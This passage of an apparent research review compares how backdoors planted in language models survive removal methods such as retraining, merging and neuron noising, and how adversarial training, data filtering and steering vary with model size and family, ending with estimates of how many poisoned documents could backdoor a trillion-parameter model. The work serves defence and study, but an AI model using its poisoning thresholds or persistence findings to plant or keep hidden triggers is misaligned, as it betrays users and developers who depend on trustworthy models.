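The replication team also retrained three backdoored models built by others, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. Two of these models are in common use. Price and colleagues built one on Llama 2 7B in 2024, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses it to test a method for finding triggers. Cadenza Labs built the other on Llama 3 8B, and *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) calls it "a validated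 sleeper agent implementation". That may be fair for a test of detectors, but the original sleeper agent was interesting because its backdoor survived further training, and this model's backdoor did not.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, generalizes from such easy cases, describing the backdoors it reviews as removable by simple realignment, meaning more training on safe answers. According to an explanation it cites, when a short trigger makes a model comply with a harmful request, the activations in the middle layers still mostly reflect the request itself, so training the model to refuse the request also overwrites the backdoor.

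Further training could plausibly remove backdoors with short triggers, but refusal training alone did not remove the random-string backdoor that Iwahana and colleagues planted in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Defences tested on Llama 2

Retraining may work better if the defender chooses the training signal with backdoors in mind. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, used the observation that very different triggers shift a model's activations in roughly the same direction. They therefore search for the shift and ignore the trigger. Their method alternates between two steps:

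1. Find a single shift $\delta$ that makes the model more likely to begin its answer to harmful requests with "Sure" and less likely to refuse. The method adds $\delta$ to the activations of the last five tokens at layer 9.
2. Train the model to refuse those requests while $\delta$ is present, and to go on answering ordinary requests well.

With $F_\theta(x, \delta)$ for the output of a model with weights $\theta$, and $L$ for the training loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the stated answer, the steps are

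$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\ \text{"Sure"}\big) - L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\ \text{refusal}\big)\Big]$$

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),\ \text{refusal}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L\big(F_\theta(x'_j),\ y'_j\big)$$

where the $x_i$ are harmful requests and the $x'_j$ are ordinary ones with good answers $y'_j$. The defender needs examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour but no knowledge of the trigger.

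Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. The attack success rates below come from a keyword check for the models that comply with harmful requests and from a code scanner for the one that writes insecure code.

| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers (5 models) | Llama 2 7B chat | 83% to 91% | 0% to 9% |
| Poisoned human feedback (2 models) | Llama 2 7B | 95% and 99% | 2.5% and 0.8% |
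| Fine-tuning on insecure code (1 model) | Mistral 7B | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The abstract reports a reduction from over 95% to under 1% for the better of the two Llama 2 models with poisoned feedback, and from 47% to 0% for the Mistral model with the year-2024 backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. Seventeen tasks are too few to rule out occasional failures. The defenders took their 1,000 examples of unwanted code from a held-out part of the attacker's own data. Real defenders would have to guess what the bad code looks like, and Zeng and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when the defender's idea of bad behaviour differs a lot from the attacker's.

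The repaired models scored slightly higher on MT-Bench than the backdoored ones, but planting the backdoors had already lowered the scores a lot. The original Llama 2 7B chat scored 6.37, and none of its five backdoored copies scored above 5.65 before or after the repair.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang et al., 2024) tested a broader set of defences on Llama 2 7B chat, with five kinds of trigger and two payloads. The table gives the average attack success rate (%) after each defence.

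| Defence | Fixed refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 84 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples | 38 | 84 |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 82 | 83 |
| Removing half the weights | 27 | 86 |
| Changing the randomness of the output | 18 | 84 |
| CROW (fine-tuning that keeps layers consistent) | 5 | 86 |
| CleanGen (replacing suspicious tokens as the model writes) | 0.1 | 42 |

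Only CleanGen had a real effect on harmful compliance, measured against the 84% average in the paper's own results without a defence. The paper's comparison of defences instead gives a baseline of 96%, which would mean that every method helped a little. This looks like a copying slip, because the baseline figures are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a backdoor that makes a model misjudge sentiment. CleanGen checks each token against a clean reference model and doesn't change the model it protects, so the backdoor is still in the weights.

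Li and colleagues suggest that a fixed refusal is easier to remove because it always links the trigger to the same words. The training data probably matters too. The 100 examples were everyday instructions, which don't train the model to refuse harmful requests, whereas Zeng and colleagues trained on harmful requests paired with refusals. The two papers used the same chat model and similar triggers, but fine-tuning did almost nothing in one and stopped over 90% of attacks in the other.

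With the same model, payload and fine-tuning data, how well the backdoor survived fine-tuning depended heavily on the trigger. The trigger "Current year: 2024" produced the fixed refusal on 55% of prompts before fine-tuning and 8.5% after, while the word "BadMagic" went from 94.5% to 70%. The year trigger was weaker from the start, but that explains only part of the gap.

### Diluting the backdoor

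Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, assume a customer who sends a clean model to an outside company for fine-tuning and gets a backdoored one back. The customer fine-tunes another copy of the clean model on a small amount of trusted data, then merges the two. If the clean original has weights $\theta_0$, the company's training added $\Delta$ and the customer's own training added $C$, the simplest way to merge gives

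$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t(\theta_0 + C) + (1-t)(\theta_0 + \Delta) = \theta_0 + tC + (1-t)\Delta$$

So merging scales down everything the company added, including the backdoor, by a factor of $1-t$. The customer's own training makes up for some of the useful ability lost in the process. By default, Chen and colleagues use a version that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. They also add dictionary definitions of a few keywords to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger, but this had little effect on its own.

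For comparison, *Lethe* also fine-tuned the backdoored models directly on clean data. On Llama 2 7B, this cut the success rate of backdoors that the attacker had edited into the weights from about 100% to under 9%. A backdoor that needs two separate trigger words still worked every time after this fine-tuning, but the full *Lethe* method cut its success rate to between 3% and 7%, depending on the task.

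The study's results for other models suggest that the apparent effect of size depends on the task. On a test of recognising emotions, larger models were harder to clean: direct fine-tuning reduced the two-word backdoor's success rate from 75% to 23% in the 1.5B GPT-2 XL and from 99% to 80% in the 6B GPT-J, and had no effect in Llama 2 7B. But on a test of classifying film reviews, the backdoor still worked every time after fine-tuning in GPT-2 XL too.

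### Llama 2 at 7B and 13B

Zeng and colleagues tested only 7B models, and Li and colleagues ran their defences only on the 7B model, so neither study shows whether a defence weakens with size. Li and colleagues planted the same five backdoors in both the 7B and 13B chat models, though. The table gives average rates in per cent.

| Payload | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentiment label | 96 | 98 |
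| Insulting answers | 33 | 57 |
| Fixed refusal | 84 | 90 |
| Harmful compliance | 84 | 90 |

The larger model learned all four kinds of backdoor at least a little better, and insults much better. Bowen and colleagues also found that larger models usually learn more from the same poisoned data. In a smaller test on the 70B model with three of the triggers, the harmful compliance backdoor worked 81% to 86% of the time, so the trend doesn't clearly continue.

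Backdoors in the 13B model also depended more strictly on the trigger. Without a trigger, the backdoored 7B models complied with about a third of harmful requests, compared with a tenth for the 13B models. Before poisoning, the rates were 21% and 11%, so planting a backdoor made the 7B model refuse less often even without the trigger, but barely changed the 13B model's refusal rate.

Chen and colleagues compared removal at 7B and 13B only once, using the two-word backdoor on the emotion test. Merging reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 3.1% at 7B and to 5.2% at 13B. They suggest that a larger model may store the backdoor more deeply, but a two-point difference is very weak evidence for this. Changing how they trained the clean copy moved the 7B result by about as much, from 3.1% to 4.8%, and other ways of merging left between 0.7% and 13.1% of attacks working on the same 7B model.

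### Why the findings on size disagree

Studies that removed backdoors from more than one size of model point in different directions.

| Study | Sizes | Method of removal | Held its backdoor better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | several Claude models | reinforcement learning | larger |
| Replication on Llama 3 | 8B and 70B | supervised retraining | smaller |
| Li and Kim, refusal backdoors | Llama 2 7B and 13B | resetting neurons, then fine-tuning | larger, but about equal if the defender could change only the added weights |
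| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B | merging with a clean copy | larger, by 2 points |
| The 2026 pruning study (DeCNIP) | Llama 2 7B and 70B | damping selected neurons | about equal |

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports opposite trends with model size for two kinds of backdoor. After clean-up fine-tuning, persistence for one type of backdoor planted with poisoned data was 91% in Qwen2.5 0.5B but only 4% in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Backdoors edited directly into the weights persisted better in larger models, though they worked only about half the time. The simplest poisoned backdoors had not taken hold properly in the 1.5B model before clean-up, so some of the apparent forgetting may be due to weak planting.

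The studies only partly agree. Larger models seem to learn most backdoors from poisoned data at least as well as smaller ones, though the 1.5B Qwen is an exception. Their backdoors may also be more robust to changes in the prompt. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) tested models of 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, and the backdoor in the largest worked more than 90% of the time on all 12 new wordings of a task. This result can't show how well a backdoor survives training, because rewording a prompt doesn't change the weights.

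A larger model's backdoor could be either harder or easier to remove. A larger model may learn a narrower link between trigger and payload, as the 13B Llama 2 did, so that training on prompts without the trigger disturbs that link less. But if a larger model learns more from each of the attacker's examples, it may also learn more from each of the defender's. The net effect would then depend on how much training each side did, and the studies used different amounts for different model sizes. The 8B model that kept its backdoor through all the further training had been trained on about a fifth as many tokens to plant the backdoor as its 70B counterpart, and its defenders used a higher learning rate.

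The optimiser, the distilled data, the trigger and the kind of clean data each changed the outcome in at least one experiment that held model size constant, sometimes by tens of percentage points. An uncontrolled difference in any of them could therefore hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one. The apparent conflict between *Sleeper Agents* and its Llama 3 replication may not be a real contradiction, because the original compared sizes under reinforcement learning and the replication used only supervised retraining.

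## Other safety interventions across sizes and families: adversarial training, data filtering and steering

Studies of backdoor removal have reached different conclusions about the effect of model size, and most compared only two sizes. Researchers have tested some other safety interventions on more sizes and families. Adversarial training retrains a finished model on inputs that misled it. Data filtering removes unwanted text before pretraining. Steering changes a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. None of the experiments below involved a backdoor, but they are better evidence on whether a result from one model holds for others.

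### Adversarial training on ten sizes of Pythia

Howe and colleagues studied whether larger models are harder to mislead. This is hard to measure in small models because many of them can't do the task even without an attack. In the team's tests of Qwen2.5 chat models, the 14B model refused 98% of harmful requests before any attack, compared with only 56% for the 0.5B model.

Classification tasks largely avoid this problem. The team replaced the last part of each model, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with a much smaller part that chooses between two classes. (This is why the study's Pythia models have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters instead of 14 million to 12 billion.) They then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples. The smallest Pythia told spam from ordinary email 98% of the time and the largest 99%, so a difference between them under attack isn't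 simply a difference in ability.

There were six tasks. The first two were detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. The next two were judging which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, and which is more harmless. The last two were checking whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer. Qwen2.5 was given only the first four.

The attacks were automated searches for a short piece of text that makes the model change its answer. The team ran longer searches on some tasks than on others to keep the attack success rates away from 0% and 100%, so the rates can be compared across model sizes but not across tasks.

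Without any defence, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On film reviews, the attack almost always worked against the smallest Pythia but worked less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it worked more often against the 6.7B model than against one with 124 million parameters. On word length, size made no visible difference. A study that tested only one of these tasks could therefore have concluded that large models are much more robust or that size is irrelevant, depending on the task.

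To defend the models, Howe and colleagues repeated the following steps:

1. Run the search against the current model on 200 training examples, and add the resulting misleading inputs to a pool.
2. Fine-tune the model on 1,000 examples, at most 80% of them from the pool and the rest unaltered.
3. Make the search longer for the next round, because the model is now harder to mislead.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

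Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to become equally robust. This suggests that a larger model may learn more from each of a defender's examples, as it usually does from an attacker's poisoned ones. The larger models still needed more computation, since running the 11.6B model takes about 1,500 times as much as running the 7.6M one. They kept whatever lead they started with but did not extend it.

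### When the attack changes

Defenders rarely know in advance what an attacker will do, so the team also tested the models on attacks that were not used in training. The training had used misleading text at the end of the input. When the text appeared 90% of the way through instead, the large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on the spam task, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it appeared at the start, the training didn't reliably help at any size, although the team ran this compute-intensive test only once per model.

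The advantage of size reversed when the defender trained on a weak attack. Howe and colleagues trained some models on inputs with random tokens at the end, then tested them with the strongest search. The search's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but large models improved less. The team suspects that small models learn a simple rule, such as treating odd endings as suspicious, that prevents the crudest failures and that large models don't need. Whether size helps a defence can therefore depend on the training attack, even within one family and one task.

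### Attackers and defenders with growing budgets

The team also asked what happens if both sides keep spending more. Let $D$ be the computation the defender has spent on adversarial training, and $A$ the computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results for each model lay roughly on a straight line, which means

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

For every size, $s$ was less than 1. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the defence compute would multiply the compute needed for the attack by only $2^{0.5} \approx 1.4$, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would gain an advantage. But larger models needed less defence compute to force the attacker to use a given amount, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending.

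This is an extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters. $A$ is the compute needed to attack one input, whereas $D$ is the compute the defender uses once for all inputs. The slope therefore shows which side gains as compute grows, but not which side uses more in total.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), a newer test on Qwen2.5 chat models, found that increasing model size from 0.5B to 7B parameters made compute-heavy search attacks require far more compute, but had much less effect on attacks that need little compute.

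### Pythia and Qwen2.5 compared

Size made less difference in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Larger Qwen2.5 models were harder to mislead on film reviews and the harmlessness comparison, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness. Larger Pythia models took more search steps to mislead than smaller ones, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

Howe and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their Qwen2.5 models cover a narrower range of sizes, from 0.5B to 14B (and only to 7B for adversarial training), and Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on a massive data set, much of it written by larger models. If small and large Qwen2.5 models learned from the same larger models, they might well have similar weaknesses, though the team did not test this.

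Every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the team could measure an attack's compute as a share of each model's training compute and compare sizes fairly. For Qwen2.5, they had to estimate the number of training tokens from figures for an earlier version, getting 18 trillion for the 0.5B model and 10.5 trillion for each of the others. In that family, the amount of training data probably varies with model size.

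Among the Qwen2.5 tests, only refusal of harmful requests showed a steady trend, with larger models more resistant at every step in size. The team attributes this to the chat models' safety training, from which larger models presumably learned more.

### Filtering the training data of a Pythia-shaped model

A developer who releases a model's weights can't stop users from retraining it, so any safeguard has to survive retraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to keep models from ever learning dangerous material. Before training, they removed text about dual-use biology, which has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause harm.

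Their models have the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B but were not trained on the Pile. The team used 500 billion tokens of web text from a collection called DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of high-quality and specialist text. Comparing a filtered model with the original Pythia 6.9B would therefore mix the effect of the filter with the effect of different data. The right comparison is with the team's own unfiltered model, which has the same architecture and was trained on the same number of tokens.

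The filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a keyword list. The strict version removes all of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in the final phase. A milder version passes the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which restores some of them, so only about 5% of that phase's documents are removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

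The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions on harmless biology that serves as a proxy for dangerous biology. When the models had to complete an answer without seeing the options, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated tests did not drop.

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on biology text related to the removed material. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Those 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the number used in the original training, and the team doesn't consider them a large amount. They expect that an attacker would find good data harder to obtain than computing power.

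Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text gave the filtered models no more knowledge of the unwanted subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when that subject comes up. Pirate retraining of the backdoored Llama models had a similar weakness.

Filtered models still answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could supply what filtering kept a model from learning. Adding circuit breaking prevented them from answering well this way, but no model withstood retraining and a helpful passage together.

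Other teams that filtered out toxic text got worse results, and their models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A backdoor is a tendency, but as few as 250 documents can plant it, so removing those documents would presumably prevent it. Finding them is difficult, since a poisoned document need not mention any subject that a keyword list would catch.

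### Does filtering work better on larger models?

*Deep Ignorance* used a single model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for harmful knowledge. It compared removing whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens within them. Hiding tokens reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, with less loss of biology knowledge.

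They measured the effect as a slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well}}$$

The slowdown grew with size for both filters. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token filtering. The models' training data grew in proportion to their size, so computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means the 1.8B model knew about as much medicine as an unfiltered model with $1.8 \text{ billion}/\sqrt{30} \approx 330$ million parameters. For a 7,000-fold slowdown, the equivalent model has about 21 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the study, so the 7,000 figure was probably extrapolated from a trend line, and "thousands" would be a safer reading.

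The slowdown measures what a model failed to learn during its original training, not how easily someone can teach it the missing material afterwards. Rathi and Radford retrained their filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, so by this measure filtering was easier to undo in them.

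In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar test at four model sizes and also tried two other methods, unlearning and suppression. Unlearning scrambles a finished model's internal representation of medicine. Suppression adds one step after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, which trains the model to assign lower probability to the removed medical documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text it took to undo each method.

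| Method | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering plus suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

The amount of training needed to undo document filtering hardly changed with model size, although the largest model had trained on nine times as much text as the smallest. As a share of pretraining, it fell about twelvefold. Similarly, the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models and their training data grow.

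Token filtering held up slightly better at the largest size, but Glarou and Jaggi had raised the share of filtered tokens there from 15% to 20%, which could explain the increase. Suppression is the only method in the table with a strong trend. It was about five times as hard to undo in the largest model as in the smallest, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting in the largest. They pretrained each model only once, so some of the jump between 224M and 521M could be due to chance.

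All these amounts, including the two million tokens, are tiny compared with the 300 million that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their style, but it needs to know the facts to answer biology questions. The subject, the filters and the model sizes also differed, so the two results don't show that a 6.9B model is thousands of times more resistant than a 1B one.

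### Steering across 36 models

To steer a model, a researcher records its activations on examples of a behaviour and its opposite, and takes the average difference. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer should push the model towards the behaviour, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Some defences against backdoors use the same idea. Yu and colleagues, for example, subtracted a "backdoor vector" from Llama 2. Steering needs no training, but it depends on finding the right place in the model and the right strength.

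In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested how well three steering methods carry over to new models. They used up to 36 models from 14 families, including Pythia and Llama 2, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

DoLa is meant to make a model's answers more factual. It compares the model's predictions at the last layer with those at an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two. The original results covered only the first Llama family. The table shows scores with and without DoLa on two tests, with the settings tuned for each model. The TruthfulQA score is the share of probability that the model gives to true answers to questions people often get wrong. In the other test, the model must pick the correct continuation of a news text.

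| Model | TruthfulQA, without → with | News facts, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51% → 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 → 0.54 | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76% → 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 → 0.51 | 69% → 68% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82% → 82% |

DoLa helped Llama 1, the family it was developed on, but it helped Pythia on only one of two tests and did nearly nothing for Llama 2. Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B have almost the same architecture, so the difference between them probably comes from their training. DoLa worsened the TruthfulQA scores of both Qwen 2 models.

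The other two methods compress a task into a vector. A researcher shows the model several examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, extracts a vector from the activations, and inserts it when the model gets a new question without examples. Da Silva and colleagues counted how often this recovered at least 90% of the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. Task vectors reached that threshold in 35% of the combinations of model and task. Function vectors, which add up the outputs of selected attention heads, reached it in 20% with the default settings and in 52% after an extensive search for better settings.

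Function vectors rest on the assumption that a few heads hold most of the information about a task. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of the model's heads. Defences that switch off a small set of heads, like the one that worked on Llama 2 but less well on Qwen2.5, may therefore fail on some models.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architectures, including their numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, attention types and activation functions, but found no pattern. They note that they couldn't control for differences in training data. They found one sign that size matters, which is that task vectors worked decently on all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more.

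### Steering and size within one family

For Llama 2, there is a direct test of size. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models towards and away from refusing harmful requests. The effect shrank as the models grew, and they fitted this curve, where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions and $y$ the largest effect at any layer:

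$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

The formula gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the drop comes between the two smaller models. It has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only three models, so a good fit is no evidence that the curve has the right shape, and the "scaling laws" in the title overstates the result.

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found a different result in Llama 3, where steering reached the same peak effect at 8B and 70B. The 70B model's text deteriorated less at high strengths, and its graph of effect against strength looked like a stretched version of the 8B model's. This suggests that steering at a fixed strength may have seemed less effective on larger Llama 2 models because they need stronger steering. Ali and colleagues list testing stronger vectors among their future work.

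Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared model families at roughly constant size by steering seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The best layers to steer were 11 to 13 out of 32 in Llama 2 and close to that in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. In Qwen2.5 they were 17 to 19 out of 28, about two thirds of the way through the model. A defender who reused the Llama 2 layer in Qwen2.5 would therefore steer at least four layers too early.

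The usable steering strength also varied. Raj chose the strongest steering that lowered scores on three ability tests by no more than a set number of percentage points, then checked it on new questions. With a limit of one point, four of Mistral's five settings passed the check and none of Llama 2's three did. With a limit of three points, the share that passed ranged from 8 of 14 for Mistral to 12 of 14 for Qwen2.5, so the ranking of the families depended on the limit. Even then, scores on school mathematics, which was not among the three tests, fell by about 10 points on average.

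According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a steering vector that works on average often has no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual inputs. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across model families, steering works better where the activations for a behaviour and its opposite are further apart. A defender might therefore be able to predict failures before using a vector.

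### Size or family

Adversarial training has the best-supported trend with size. Larger models needed fewer examples in both Pythia and Qwen2.5, and in Pythia this held across three orders of magnitude in model size, although initial robustness depended on the task and the family. Data filtering also has a measured trend, but only up to 1.8 billion parameters, and its direction depends on whether one measures what the model failed to learn or how quickly it catches up. Nobody has run the same filter on several architectures, so there is no evidence about how much the family matters for filtering.

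Steering results vary mostly by model family, and the two tests of size within a family gave conflicting results. The differences between families probably arise because researchers must choose a layer, direction and strength for steering, and the best choices differ between models. Backdoor defences that select components also depend on model-specific choices, which is a disadvantage compared with further training.

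Noising neurons, as the Sophos team did on Pythia and Llama 2, is more like steering than training because it changes a few chosen places in the network. The steering results therefore suggest that its settings, and perhaps its success, would vary between model families even at the same size.

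## What carries over to frontier systems

The systems that people use today differ from a 7B model of 2023 in at least six ways:

- Llama 2 7B has 7 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.
- Llama 2 is a dense model, which means that it uses all its parameters for every token. Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for any one token.
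- Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe a 70B model from Swiss universities that saw 15 trillion.
- Meta used reinforcement learning to make Llama 2-Chat more helpful and safer. Developers now also use it to train models on long tasks. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of the software company Cursor, which took Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and added more pretraining, a little supervised training and large-scale reinforcement learning.
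- Llama 2 writes text for a person to read. An agent (a model that uses tools) edits files and runs commands, so a payload can be an action.
- Most frontier systems have closed weights, so outsiders can't scan, noise or retrain them.

Closed weights are less of an obstacle than they were in 2023, because open-weight models have come closer to the frontier. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored models on four benchmarks relative to the best results of their period, and Llama 2 70B got 39.9 while GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been 8 points behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

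The gap between open and closed models may be larger than it appears on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares them on 17 benchmarks and puts the open models' lag at 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. A newsletter post, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. Researchers who work only with open weights could not study the effects of that training.

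### Five kinds of claim

Results carry over most safely when they show only that something can happen. Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents kept their backdoors through safety training, which is enough to refute the idea that safety training always removes backdoors. It doesn't show how often backdoors would survive in a frontier system. Such results are also more useful to attackers than to defenders, since an attack only has to work sometimes.

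A ranking of methods is less certain to carry over, but it often does, because many differences between models raise or lower all the scores together. For example, Lin and colleagues found that planting a known backdoor and training it away worked better than fine-tuning on clean data in Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The ranking can change if one method depends on something that differs between models, such as a small set of attention heads that implements most of the backdoor.

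Trends with size are riskier to extrapolate to frontier systems. Howe and colleagues found that larger Pythia models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones across three orders of magnitude in size, which is unusually good evidence. But a trend can flatten or reverse outside the measured range, and studies of backdoor removal have found trends with size in opposite directions.

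Exact rates and thresholds hardly carry over. The Sophos team noised a share of 0.00002 of the neurons in Pythia and 0.000013 in Llama 2, the only two model families it tested. Anyone who noises neurons in a new model has to find the right share again.

Failure to find an effect in a small model is the weakest basis for predicting how a larger one will behave. Biderman and colleagues found that the link between a model's accuracy and how often terms occurred in its training data was largely absent in Pythia models up to 1.4 billion parameters, but clear from 2.8 billion up. Similarly, an attack may fail on a small model because the model is too weak to learn it.

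### From 13 billion parameters to a trillion

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To apply this to a model with a trillion parameters, we have to go a long way beyond the data:

$$\frac{13 \text{ billion}}{600 \text{ million}} \approx 22 \qquad\qquad \frac{1 \text{ trillion}}{13 \text{ billion}} \approx 77$$

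The experiment covers about 4.4 doublings in model size, and extrapolating to a trillion parameters adds another 6.3. A slope too small for the experiment to detect might therefore matter at that size.

We can estimate how much. Suppose that the minimum number of documents $N$ follows a power law in the number of parameters $P$, so that $N \propto P^k$. At every size, 100 documents failed and 250 worked. The minimum can therefore have changed by a factor of at most 2.5 between the smallest and the largest model, which limits $k$:

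$$22^{k} \le 2.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \le \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 22} \approx 0.30 \qquad\qquad 77^{0.30} \approx 3.7$$

A trillion-parameter model would need up to $250 \times 3.7$, or roughly 900, poisoned documents if the minimum number rises as fast as the data allow, and about 30 if it falls equally fast. The old assumption of a fixed percentage would give $250 \times 77$, or about 19,000. The experiment therefore narrows the estimate, but only if the same power law holds over another 77-fold increase in model size, which the data cannot confirm. The calculation also applies only to this simple backdoor, which makes the model write gibberish, and to models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

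"A trillion parameters" can also mean very different things. In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward neurons in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token:

$$y = \sum_{i\, \in\, \text{chosen experts}} r_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

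Here $h$ is the token's vector, $E_i$ is expert $i$ and $r_i$ is the weight that the router gives it. Suppose a model has 40 layers, each with 64 experts of 100 million parameters, and the router picks two experts per layer. The experts have 256 billion parameters in total, but each token uses only 8 billion of them. With another 4 billion in the attention layers and other shared parts, the model has 260 billion total parameters and 12 billion active ones. (These numbers are invented.)

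The website Brain Drip lists MiniMax M2.5 with 230 billion total and 10 billion active parameters, and GLM-5 with 744 billion total and 40 billion active. MiniMax M2.5 is about 18 times as large as Souly and colleagues' largest model by total parameters, but smaller by active parameters. Applying their results to it therefore requires extrapolating to a larger size only if size is measured by total parameters.

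For poisoning attacks on mixture-of-experts models, it isn't clear whether the active or the total parameter count matters more. A poisoned document changes only the experts its tokens are routed to, which suggests the active count. But the total count limits how much the model can store, and it is probably more relevant to a defender who has to search all the weights for a backdoor.

### Stronger pretraining made one defence fail

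Frontier models also differ from Llama 2 in how well their developers pretrained them. The most direct evidence that this affects backdoor removal comes from models that match images with captions. *CleanCLIP* (2023) describes a removal method that fine-tunes such models on clean image-caption pairs with two objectives at once. One keeps images and captions matched, and the other trains on images and text separately. The backdoors worked about 99.9% of the time before this training and far less often afterwards, and the models classified ordinary images as well as before. The second objective caused most of the drop in backdoor success, but used alone, it also made the model worse.

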